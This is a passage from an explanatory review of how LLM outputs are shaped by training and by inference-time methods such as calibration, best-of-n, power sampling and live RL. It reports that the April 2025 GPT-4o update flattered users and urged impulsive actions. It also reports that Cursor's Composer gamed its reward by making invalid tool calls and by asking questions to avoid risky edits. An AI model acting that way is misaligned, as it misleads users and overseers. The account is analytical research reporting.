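Some of the lost calibration may remain inside the chat model. *BaseCal* (2026) tries to recover it from the model's internal activity. An earlier method instead rescaled the chat model's output probabilities to match the base model's. For multiple-choice questions, raising the temperature to lower every confidence often improves calibration, because the answer is a single token.

### Asking the model how sure it is

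Most users never see the probabilities, but they can ask a chat model to state its confidence. The number it writes is made of sampled tokens, and training shapes it like any other part of a reply. If a reward model gives higher scores to confident-sounding replies, the chat model learns to sound confident.

Stated confidence can be badly wrong. *BAS* (2026) tested five models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and found calibration errors typically between 60 and 90 percentage points. The researchers then used questions with known answers to replace each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. For example, if only 20% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right, the system reports 20%. This reduced the errors to a few points, but the correction holds only for questions like those used to make it. It also can't make a model better at distinguishing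 its right answers from its wrong ones. A system that reported 20% for every question could be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Instruction-tuned models also give an answer higher confidence when the conversation presents it as their own output than when the user supplies it, according to an experiment cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats this as a basic cause of miscalibration and proposes a remedy at inference that needs no retraining. Most benchmarks make miscalibration worse by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

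Reinforcement learning can reward accurate confidence if the developer chooses the reward carefully. Suppose a model states a confidence $c$ and loses $(1-c)^2$ points if its answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time loses the fewest points on average when it states $c$ = 0.7, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its average score. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before and after reasoning, with separate rewards for the two estimates and for the answer. The training questions are maths problems with known answers. Most requests for advice have no such answer, so a developer can't calculate the same reward for them.

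## Can a reward be optimised at inference instead?

A system can optimise a reward at inference without updating the model's weights. It can apply best-of-n, use a reward to steer a reply token by token, or favour replies to which the model assigns high probability.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n replies to the same prompt, independently of each other, and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The user sees one ordinary reply, but it comes from a new output distribution. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single draw from the reference model scores no higher than reply $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two replies have the same reward, the system returns $y$ when all n draws score at most as high as $y$, but not all of them score lower. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*,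 this gives

$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

In the lottery example, the reference model gives the three replies probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in order of increasing reward. Best-of-4 returns the made-up numbers only if all four samples produce them, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or 0.13. The probability that none of the four samples is the best reply is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. Best-of-4 therefore returns "I can't tell you that." with probability 0.66 − 0.13 = 0.53, and the reply explaining that the draw is random with probability 1 − 0.66 = 0.34.

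Beirami and colleagues prove two upper bounds for best-of-n. Its win rate, the chance that its reply beats a single reply from the reference model, is at most $n/(n+1)$. Best-of-n draws $n$ replies and its opponent draws one. Each of these $n + 1$ replies is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins one time in $n + 1$. Ties lower the win rate further. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

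| n | Highest possible win rate | Highest possible KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 nats |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 nats |

The lottery example stays below both limits at n = 4, with a win rate of 76% and a divergence of 0.52 nats, because draws from only three possible replies often repeat. The win rates count the reply with the higher reward-model score as the winner, but people may prefer the other reply.

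Many earlier papers treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues disprove this with a model that has two equally likely replies. The divergence in this case cannot exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats), but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when n is small compared with the number of likely replies, as with most requests for long text. It can give far too high a value for a question like "What is the capital of France?"

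### How best-of-n compares with RLHF

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) puts best-of-n and RLHF in one family, since both reweight the reference distribution towards replies with higher rewards. The RLHF target multiplies a reply's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Best-of-n multiplies it by about $nF(y)^{n-1}$ when each possible reply has a small probability.

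The RLHF multiplier depends on the size of the reward, but the best-of-n multiplier depends only on the reply's rank. If the best lottery reply had a reward of 10 instead of 2, best-of-4 would still return it 34% of the time. The RLHF target at β = 1 would give it a probability of 99.9%.

The next table uses the original rewards, with β chosen so that both distributions are 0.52 nats from the reference model.

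| | Reference | Best-of-4 | RLHF target, β = 0.755 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up numbers | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| "I can't tell you that." | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| "I don't know, because the draw is random." | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| Win rate against the reference | 50% | 76.0% | 75.4% |

The RLHF target has the higher average reward because it maximises average reward for a given divergence. Best-of-4 wins slightly more often. The probabilities of individual replies differ considerably, even though the average rewards and win rates are close.

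Gui and colleagues show that this closeness holds generally for win rates. Replacing each reward in the RLHF formula with its percentile among the reference model's replies gives the highest possible win rate at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n comes within 1 percentage point of that maximum, with the largest gap at n = 2. The two methods are therefore nearly equivalent if the aim is to win comparisons, the reference model has many possible replies, and RLHF training reaches its target, but they can differ a lot if the size of the reward matters.

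Training can also move the output distribution further than best-of-n can. Best-of-n multiplies a reply's probability by at most n, so a one-in-a-million reply remains rare under best-of-64. In the lottery example, best-of-n needs about 28 draws to return the best reply as often as the RLHF target does at β = 0.25, and each further nat of divergence requires nearly three times as many draws. Training has no such limit, because each round starts from the model that the previous round produced.

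Best-of-n also needs extra compute at every request. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra replies and runs the reward model 16 times. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning generated 256,000 replies in total, and best-of-16 would generate that many extra replies after about 17,000 requests. This comparison leaves out the compute for the gradient steps, but with a popular product, best-of-16 would still soon use more extra compute than the reinforcement learning did. The system can generate the replies in parallel, but it can't show the user the first word until it has chosen a reply.

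With best-of-n, a developer who is still experimenting can switch reward models without any training and vary n from one request to the next. The method also needs no estimate of the KL divergence. Gui and colleagues consider such estimates hard to make reliably and easy for an optimiser to exploit.

A variant called rewind-and-repeat keeps drawing until a reply reaches a set reward. With a threshold of 1 in the lottery example, it takes 2.5 draws on average and gets an average reward of 1.25, more than best-of-4 gets with four draws. But its divergence is 0.92 nats, compared with 0.52 for best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues find that this trade-off holds more generally, with rewind-and-repeat getting more reward from a given amount of computation and best-of-n staying closer to the reference model for a given win rate.

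### When the reward model is wrong

Both training and inference can over-optimise a flawed reward model, raising the scores it gives while making the replies worse. Suppose the reference model has a 1% chance of claiming to have inside information about the lottery draw, and the reward model mistakenly gives that reply 5 points. The other three replies keep their rewards and share the remaining 99% of the probability.

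| Method | Chance of the false claim |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% |
| Best-of-4 | 4% |
| Best-of-64 | 47% |
| RLHF target, β = 1 | 41% |
| RLHF target, β = 0.5 | 96% |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of the 100,000 comparisons it labelled. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

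The gold score rose at first and then fell, under both methods, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{bon}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.25, for example, the peak would come at $d = 2$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or roughly best-of-150. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

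PPO had a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n when it reached the same gold score, and also when its gold score began to fall. Some changes to a model's weights alter its replies, and so increase the divergence, without affecting reward. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard two methods have optimised. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold scores looked much more alike, though PPO's peaked slightly higher.

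Adding a KL penalty to PPO didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty worked like stopping the run early, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their training settings. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

Random error in the reward model can explain only part of this. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, and both follow a bell curve, true quality rises half as much as the proxy score and never falls as that score increases. For true quality to fall, the errors must get worse at high scores, as with the false claim about inside information.

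A 2026 follow-up asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln M$, the data can't support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Data also has steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

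They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results, for both best-of-n and direct reweighting of replies by their rewards. As in the 2022 study, the "true" preferences came from another reward model, so the experiments don't capture any mistakes that reward models share but people don't make.

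### Is best-of-n the best way to choose?

Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable average reward, and proposed a more complicated selection rule. Sriraman and Block argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) that win rate is often a better metric than average reward, because people's comparisons show which reply is better but not by how much. They measure the reward model's error, ε, by how often it disagrees with the true order of two ordinary replies from the reference model.

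Their theorem compares best-of-n with any other model π\*, for example an ideal one. Ignoring a constant factor, best-of-n's win rate falls short of that model's by at most

$$n\,\varepsilon \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + E_m(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad m = \frac{n}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The ε term grows with n, because a larger search finds more of the reward model's mistakes. $E_m$ shrinks as n grows. It is the total probability that π\* gives to replies in excess of $m$ times their reference probability, which is roughly what a search of that size can't find. If π\* always gives the best lottery reply, whose reference probability is 0.1, then $E_4$ is 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 and $E_{10}$ is zero.

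When n is chosen to balance the two, best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no other method that only samples from the reference model and queries the reward model can guarantee a much better win rate. This is consistent with the results of Huang and colleagues, who measured average reward and made different assumptions about the reward model's errors.

The theorem is more useful for explaining why a moderate n works best than for choosing n. With ε = 0.1, the part of the bound that grows with n is already 0.92 at n = 4. Two win rates can't differ by more than 1, so a bound that large guarantees almost nothing.

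Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that doesn't get worse as the number of draws grows. It returns a random reply from a fixed fraction of the highest-scoring draws, such as the top eight of 64 or the top 80 of 640. In both cases the reply comes from roughly the top eighth, so extra draws don't push it towards the most extreme scores. The developer still has to choose the fraction, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common.

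### Steering a reply as the model writes it

Best-of-n uses as much compute on a reply that went wrong in its first sentence as on a good one. Guided decoding applies the reward earlier, using a value model to predict the final score from the unfinished reply. At each step, it multiplies every candidate token's probability by $e^{V/\beta}$, where $V$ is the predicted score once that token is added, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

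This is the token-by-token formula for the RLHF target, so with a perfect value model, guided decoding would sample from that target without changing the language model. A real value model makes errors, and the system has to run it on many candidate tokens at every step.

Blockwise decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces the computation needed. The model writes several versions of the next stretch of text, the system keeps the one with the highest value, and the model continues from there. According to Beirami and colleagues, it generally achieves a trade-off between reward and KL divergence similar to that of best-of-n, while using about a tenth as many candidates.

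Suppose, for simplicity, that a reply has five blocks whose qualities are independent and add up, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the best of four versions of each block improves the total by about 5.1 points on average. Choosing the best of four whole replies uses the same number of tokens but improves it by only 2.3, because each whole reply mixes good and bad blocks. Matching the blockwise result would take about 57 whole replies. Both methods would then have a KL divergence of about 3 nats from the reference model, so blockwise decoding saves computation but doesn't stay closer to that model. The calculation assumes that the system can judge each block correctly before the reply is finished, which is often difficult.

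### Sampling from a sharpened base model

Power sampling uses no reward model and favours replies to which the base model already assigns high probability. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each whole reply to a power α, usually 4, and rescale. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, point out that the resulting distribution is the RLHF target for the reward $\beta(\alpha - 1)\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Power sampling can therefore be seen as optimising a reward at inference, with the base model's log-probability as the reward.

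Lowering the temperature has a different effect from power sampling because temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose token A has probability 0.4 and only one possible continuation, while token B has probability 0.6 and two equally likely continuations. The three possible replies then have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A temperature of ¼ raises 0.4 and 0.6 to the fourth power, which gives A a 16% chance after rescaling. Power sampling raises the probabilities of the three whole replies to the fourth power, which gives A a 61% chance, because each reply that starts with B is less likely than the one that starts with A.

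Nobody can compute these probabilities for real text, since they depend on every possible reply. Karan and Du instead use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose total is unknown. The model writes some text, and the system then picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. It accepts the new version $y'$ in place of the old version $y$ with probability

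$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')^{\alpha}\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^{\alpha}\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

where $p$ is the base model's probability and $q(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ when the current version is $y$. The system makes ten such attempts, adds a block of 192 tokens, and repeats. On maths problems, this generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition maths (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

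| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO training on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning with GRPO on maths and beat it on programming, which the GRPO run hadn't trained on. However, lowering the temperature, which adds almost no computation, accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on maths. Power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO in Karan and Du's results, about 60 points on HumanEval, came from a Phi model whose score had fallen from 21.3% to 13.4% during GRPO training, so the gap reflects an unsuccessful training run as well as a good sampler.

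Power sampling has done less well on harder tests. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the model trained with reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On AIME 2025, power sampling scored 13.8%, about the same as greedy decoding at 13.3%, while the trained model scored 22.9%. Power sampling gave no improvement on AIME 2024. Across the AIME problems, it increased the share of responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%.

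Talwar and colleagues question whether the samplers reach the power distribution. They found that Metropolis–Hastings with a high α mostly accepts changes that make the text more likely, and then gets stuck. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a method that extends many partial replies in parallel and copies the promising ones. The paper reports accuracy similar to the original sampler's at 7 to 40 times the speed. When Talwar and colleagues ran this method with 64 partial replies, the final 64 descended from only six distinct beginnings.

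A simple version of best-of-n that periodically copied the most likely partial replies achieved most of the same gains. Talwar and colleagues also trained a model to match the power distribution much more closely than the samplers do, but its accuracy gains were inconsistent across models and tasks. The original improvements therefore seem to come from picking likely replies, and the exact shape of the distribution seems to matter little.

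Using likelihood to combine several answers can also make the result worse. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) weighted the votes of eight sampled solutions using the power distribution. On two sets of maths and physics problems, this did 2 to 18 percentage points worse than giving each solution one vote, for all three models tested. With weighted votes, a single very probable solution can outvote all the others even if it is wrong.

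### Prompting a base model

A developer can also change a base model's output distribution by changing the prompt. Lin and colleagues, who compared the tokens chosen by Llama-2 and its chat version, tested this with a method called URIAL, which places general instructions and three fixed examples of questions with well-written answers before each user's question. The base model then continues the pattern.

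When a judging model scored responses to a varied set of test prompts, base models with URIAL matched or beat the SFT-only Mistral-7B-Instruct and the RLHF-trained Llama-2-70B-chat. This supports the view that much of chat training teaches style, since the three examples in URIAL's prompt can't add much knowledge. But the judging model may have given higher scores to a familiar style.

URIAL doesn't calculate a reward, so strictly speaking it doesn't optimise one at inference. People choose its examples in advance, and including them makes the prompt longer for every request.

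Changing only the first word of a model's answers can improve its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' trained model began its answers with "Alright". When they forced the base model to do the same, its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. When they also replaced the base model's later tokens with the trained model's wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of all tokens, accuracy reached 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Most of the gain therefore depended on choices later in each problem.

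### Combining training and selection

Developers can use best-of-n to produce training data, which avoids generating n replies for every request. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on replies selected this way. Gui and colleagues found that imitating only the winning replies brought little improvement. Their method, BoNBoN, also trains on the worst of the n replies and raises the probability of the best relative to the worst. On a dialogue dataset with n = 8, it achieved a higher win rate than other training methods for a given change in reply length.

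BOND, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, trains a model to match the whole best-of-n distribution by minimising a mix of the KL divergences in both directions. The process can be repeated from the improved model. Best-of-2 squares the chance that a reply scores no higher than a given level, so applying best-of-2 to a model that already imitates best-of-2 gives best-of-4. After ten perfect rounds, the model would match best-of-1,024 while generating only one reply at inference. In the researchers' tests on summarisation and on Google's Gemma models, BOND compared well with other RLHF algorithms. It would also pass on the reward model's mistakes, since it imitates whatever best-of-n selects.

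InfAlign, another method from Google researchers, is for the opposite situation, where the developer already plans to use best-of-n after release. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average reward of a single reply, which may be the wrong goal when the system will keep only the best of several. For example, a model that always writes replies worth 6 points has a higher average reward than one that writes replies worth 10 points 30% of the time and 3 points otherwise, but the second model scores higher on average if the system generates two replies and keeps the better one.

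| | Average of one reply | Average after best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Variable model | 5.1 | 8.3 |

Ordinary training would favour the steady model, but the variable one is better for best-of-4. InfAlign shows that the best model for a given selection procedure is the solution to a standard RLHF problem with a transformed reward. For best-of-n, the transformation gives extra reward to the highest-ranking replies. In the paper's tests, models trained this way had higher win rates after selection than models trained with ordinary RLHF methods. BOND and InfAlign do change the weights, but only during training.

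The same approach applies when an attacker selects the reply. An attacker needs only one harmful reply, and a model that gives one 1% of the time has a 63% chance of giving at least one in 100 attempts. InfAlign gives extra weight to the lowest-ranking replies, so that training concentrates on making the worst ones rarer.

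## What happens when a model keeps learning after release?

When a model keeps learning after release, feedback from its use changes its weights, which changes its later replies. In a typical chat product, the delay between feedback and the updated model is months. The code editor Cursor has cut it to a few hours, and some experimental systems update a model while it is still working on a problem. Shorter delays leave less time to test each new version.

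### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. Each update involved new post-training, followed by automated evaluations, conversations with expert testers, and A/B tests. The A/B tests gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users.

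In the GPT-4o update released on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The update also changed how the model used stored memories and included fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

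OpenAI fixed this in two steps. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. If $s$ is the system prompt and $x$ is the user's message, the reply $y$ is drawn from $P_\theta(y \mid s, x)$. The first step changed $s$ and the second changed the weights, $\theta$.

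The new prompt was an inference-time fix that required no training and could change replies as soon as the servers used it, but the tendencies it was meant to counter were still in the weights. OpenAI says the prompt mitigated much of the problem. OpenAI then replaced the weights by loading the earlier checkpoint, which it had kept, so this step required no training either. Going back to that checkpoint also discarded anything useful the model had learned from the update.

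OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users in the A/B test, who liked the model. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win.

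### Cursor's retraining loop

Tab was the first model that Cursor retrained several times a day on users' reactions. It predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). SpaceXAI has since acquired Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

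In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make a suggestion above that threshold and show nothing below it. The model never has to output an estimate of $p$. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

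A developer could get a similar result by filtering suggestions at inference. Jain describes a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a competing product, which found that a small separate model scored each situation using 11 features and blocked the suggestion if the score was below 15%. This filter changes what users see without changing the main model's output distribution, whereas Cursor trained the main model to produce fewer bad suggestions.

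The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over comparable use, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Programmers benefited by seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

RLHF needs fresh replies from the current model, which the training software can generate and score at any time. The reward for Cursor's Tab model comes from programmers' reactions, so Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to collect data for the next update. Each release and round of data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. Panchenko's objection that the RLHF loop adds no new human judgement doesn't apply to Tab, because every round brings in new reactions.

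In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code by making tool calls, which are pieces of output that other software carries out. A cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint and collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it.
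2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint on its test suites, including its own benchmark of coding tasks.
5. If there are no significant regressions, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a computer well but a user badly. Jackson and colleagues give this as the main reason for training on real sessions. In their A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. These figures are Cursor's own, and the company did not publish sample sizes or margins of error with them.

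Composer's weights stay fixed while it writes a reply, as they do in a chat product whose model is updated twice a year. But a new checkpoint could replace the old one during a long coding session, and unless Cursor keeps the session on the old version, replies an hour apart could come from different weights.

The fast loop hasn't replaced ordinary releases. Composer 2.5 came out as a named version, and Cursor credits its improvement to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

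### How Composer gamed its reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which Composer learned to avoid bad rewards. In one, Composer began making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor's software originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer never received the negative reward for failing.

A discarded example produces no update, so training didn't reward the broken calls directly. Instead, each failed attempt at a hard task probably made similar attempts less likely, and some of the lost probability went to broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

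The second case was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions can help when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped the trend, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor's staff saw this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

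Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also easier to detect, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done. They acknowledge that this depends on the reward capturing what users want. The GPT-4o update is a counterexample, since real users rated the replies and gave higher ratings to those that agreed with them. Coding offers better protection because a broken program often fails visibly. But most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, and a fault that appears months later won't affect the reward for that edit.

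### Training on the test questions

Test-time training aims to help with the user's current request, whereas feedback in the OpenAI and Cursor systems can only help with later ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines test-time training as updating a model's weights during deployment for the current query or session. The idea is older than chat models. In the 1970s, statisticians fitted a model to the stored examples nearest to each new case. More recently, DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier versions of a problem and trained on those by reinforcement learning.

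Reinforcement learning after release needs a reward, but nobody has marked the model's answers yet. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gets the reward from a vote. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to each question and takes the most common as a provisional label. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The system then updates the weights with GRPO on 32 of the 64 answers, and repeats the process over the whole set of questions.

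The table shows the percentage of correct single answers before and after TTRL on AIME 2024 and the easier MATH-500.

| Model | AIME before | AIME after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 | 46.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 | 10.0 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 51.0 |

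The largest gain was in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also improved with random rewards. Partly for this reason, Zuo and colleagues tested more model families. Most of these also improved, though often by less.

Voting can directly help only where the most common answer is right. At the start of training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right on 37% of the AIME questions, while a single answer was right only 12.9% of the time. A model that learned to always give the majority answer would therefore score about 37%. That accounts for most of this model's gain, and it is a form of sharpening, because the reward contains no outside information about which answers are correct.

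TTRL sometimes raises a model's average single-answer accuracy above that of the starting model's majority vote. On another set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat its starting 16-answer vote by more than 20 points this way. The votes serve as training labels, and they become more accurate as the model improves. What the model learns from questions where the vote is right can also help it answer questions where the vote is wrong.

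Zuo and colleagues add another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 12 and eight samples give 7, 7, 7, 12, 3, 20, 5 and 9. The vote picks 7, which is wrong. But 3, 20, 5 and 9 get a reward of 0, as they would with the correct label, so half the rewards are right. On AIME, where the model's wrong answers were widely scattered, 92% of the rewards were right at the start. Even when many rewards are right, though, the update can still be harmful. In the example, the 7s are rewarded and the 12 is not, so the update on that question pushes the model toward 7.

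Some of the improvement may come from shorter replies. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average reply shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Replies were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the starting model may often have reached the limit before finishing its answer. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%. Zuo and colleagues say that TTRL fails when the model knows too little about the task, and some of their runs failed because of poor settings for temperature and batch size.

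The researchers ran the experiments on eight A100 GPUs and trained for 80 episodes on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions. If an episode is one pass through the set, the run generated about 154,000 answers for voting. TTRL is therefore closer to a small training run on unlabeled questions than to answering a user's question.

### Training on a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to one problem at a time. In its method, TTT-Discover, the trained model is only a means of finding a single outstanding solution. The problem must have a graded score that a program can calculate, such as how fast a piece of code runs.

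The system keeps a buffer of solutions found so far. In each of 50 rounds, it selects eight starting points from the buffer, and the model makes 64 attempts to improve on each. A program scores the 512 results, the system adds them to the buffer, and one gradient step updates the model's weights for the next round. At the end, the system returns the best solution from any round.

Ordinary policy gradient training maximises the average reward, which would favour safe, mediocre attempts. TTT-Discover maximises

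$$\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\kappa R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\kappa$ controls how much the best attempts count. In the earlier example of a steady and a variable model, the steady one has the higher average reward, 6 against 5.1. But with κ = 1 it scores 6 on this objective and the variable model scores 8.8. As κ grows, the objective approaches the highest reward the model can get. A large κ makes early training unstable and a small one weakens the signal later, so the system adjusts κ for each starting point. It also keeps a KL penalty against the original weights.

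To choose starting points, the system gives every solution $s$ in the buffer the score

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward reached from that solution, and $P(s)$ is higher for solutions that rank well. $T$ counts all the expansions so far, $n(s)$ counts those from $s$ or its descendants, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. Rarely expanded solutions therefore get a bonus, which stops the system from working on a few early favourites for the whole run.

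The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights. A run consists of 25,600 attempts and costs about $500. The table compares the results with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model with frozen weights.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
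| Bound in a number theory problem posed by Erdős (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Bound in an autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Running time of a GPU program, in microseconds | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Score in a programming contest | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

TTT-Discover beat the frozen model in all four cases, but it didn't beat the earlier AI record on the autocorrelation inequality. On a second GPU task, it did no better than the top human entry. The frozen model also set a new record on the Erdős problem, so breaking a record doesn't by itself show that training was necessary.

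For the GPU program, the researchers turned off parts of the method to see what each contributed. They measured these times with their own software, so the times differ slightly from those above.

| Weights | Each attempt starts from | Best time, in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Scratch | 5,352 |
| Trained | Scratch | 5,274 |
| Frozen | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Trained | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |

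Training barely helped when every attempt started from scratch. Reusing earlier solutions brought most of the improvement, even with frozen weights, but the system needed both training and reuse to beat the best human time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tuned the complete method more than the reduced versions, so the exact differences in performance are uncertain.

TTT-Discover can't yet handle problems where an answer is simply right or wrong, or where no program can score it, which excludes most of what people ask a chat model.

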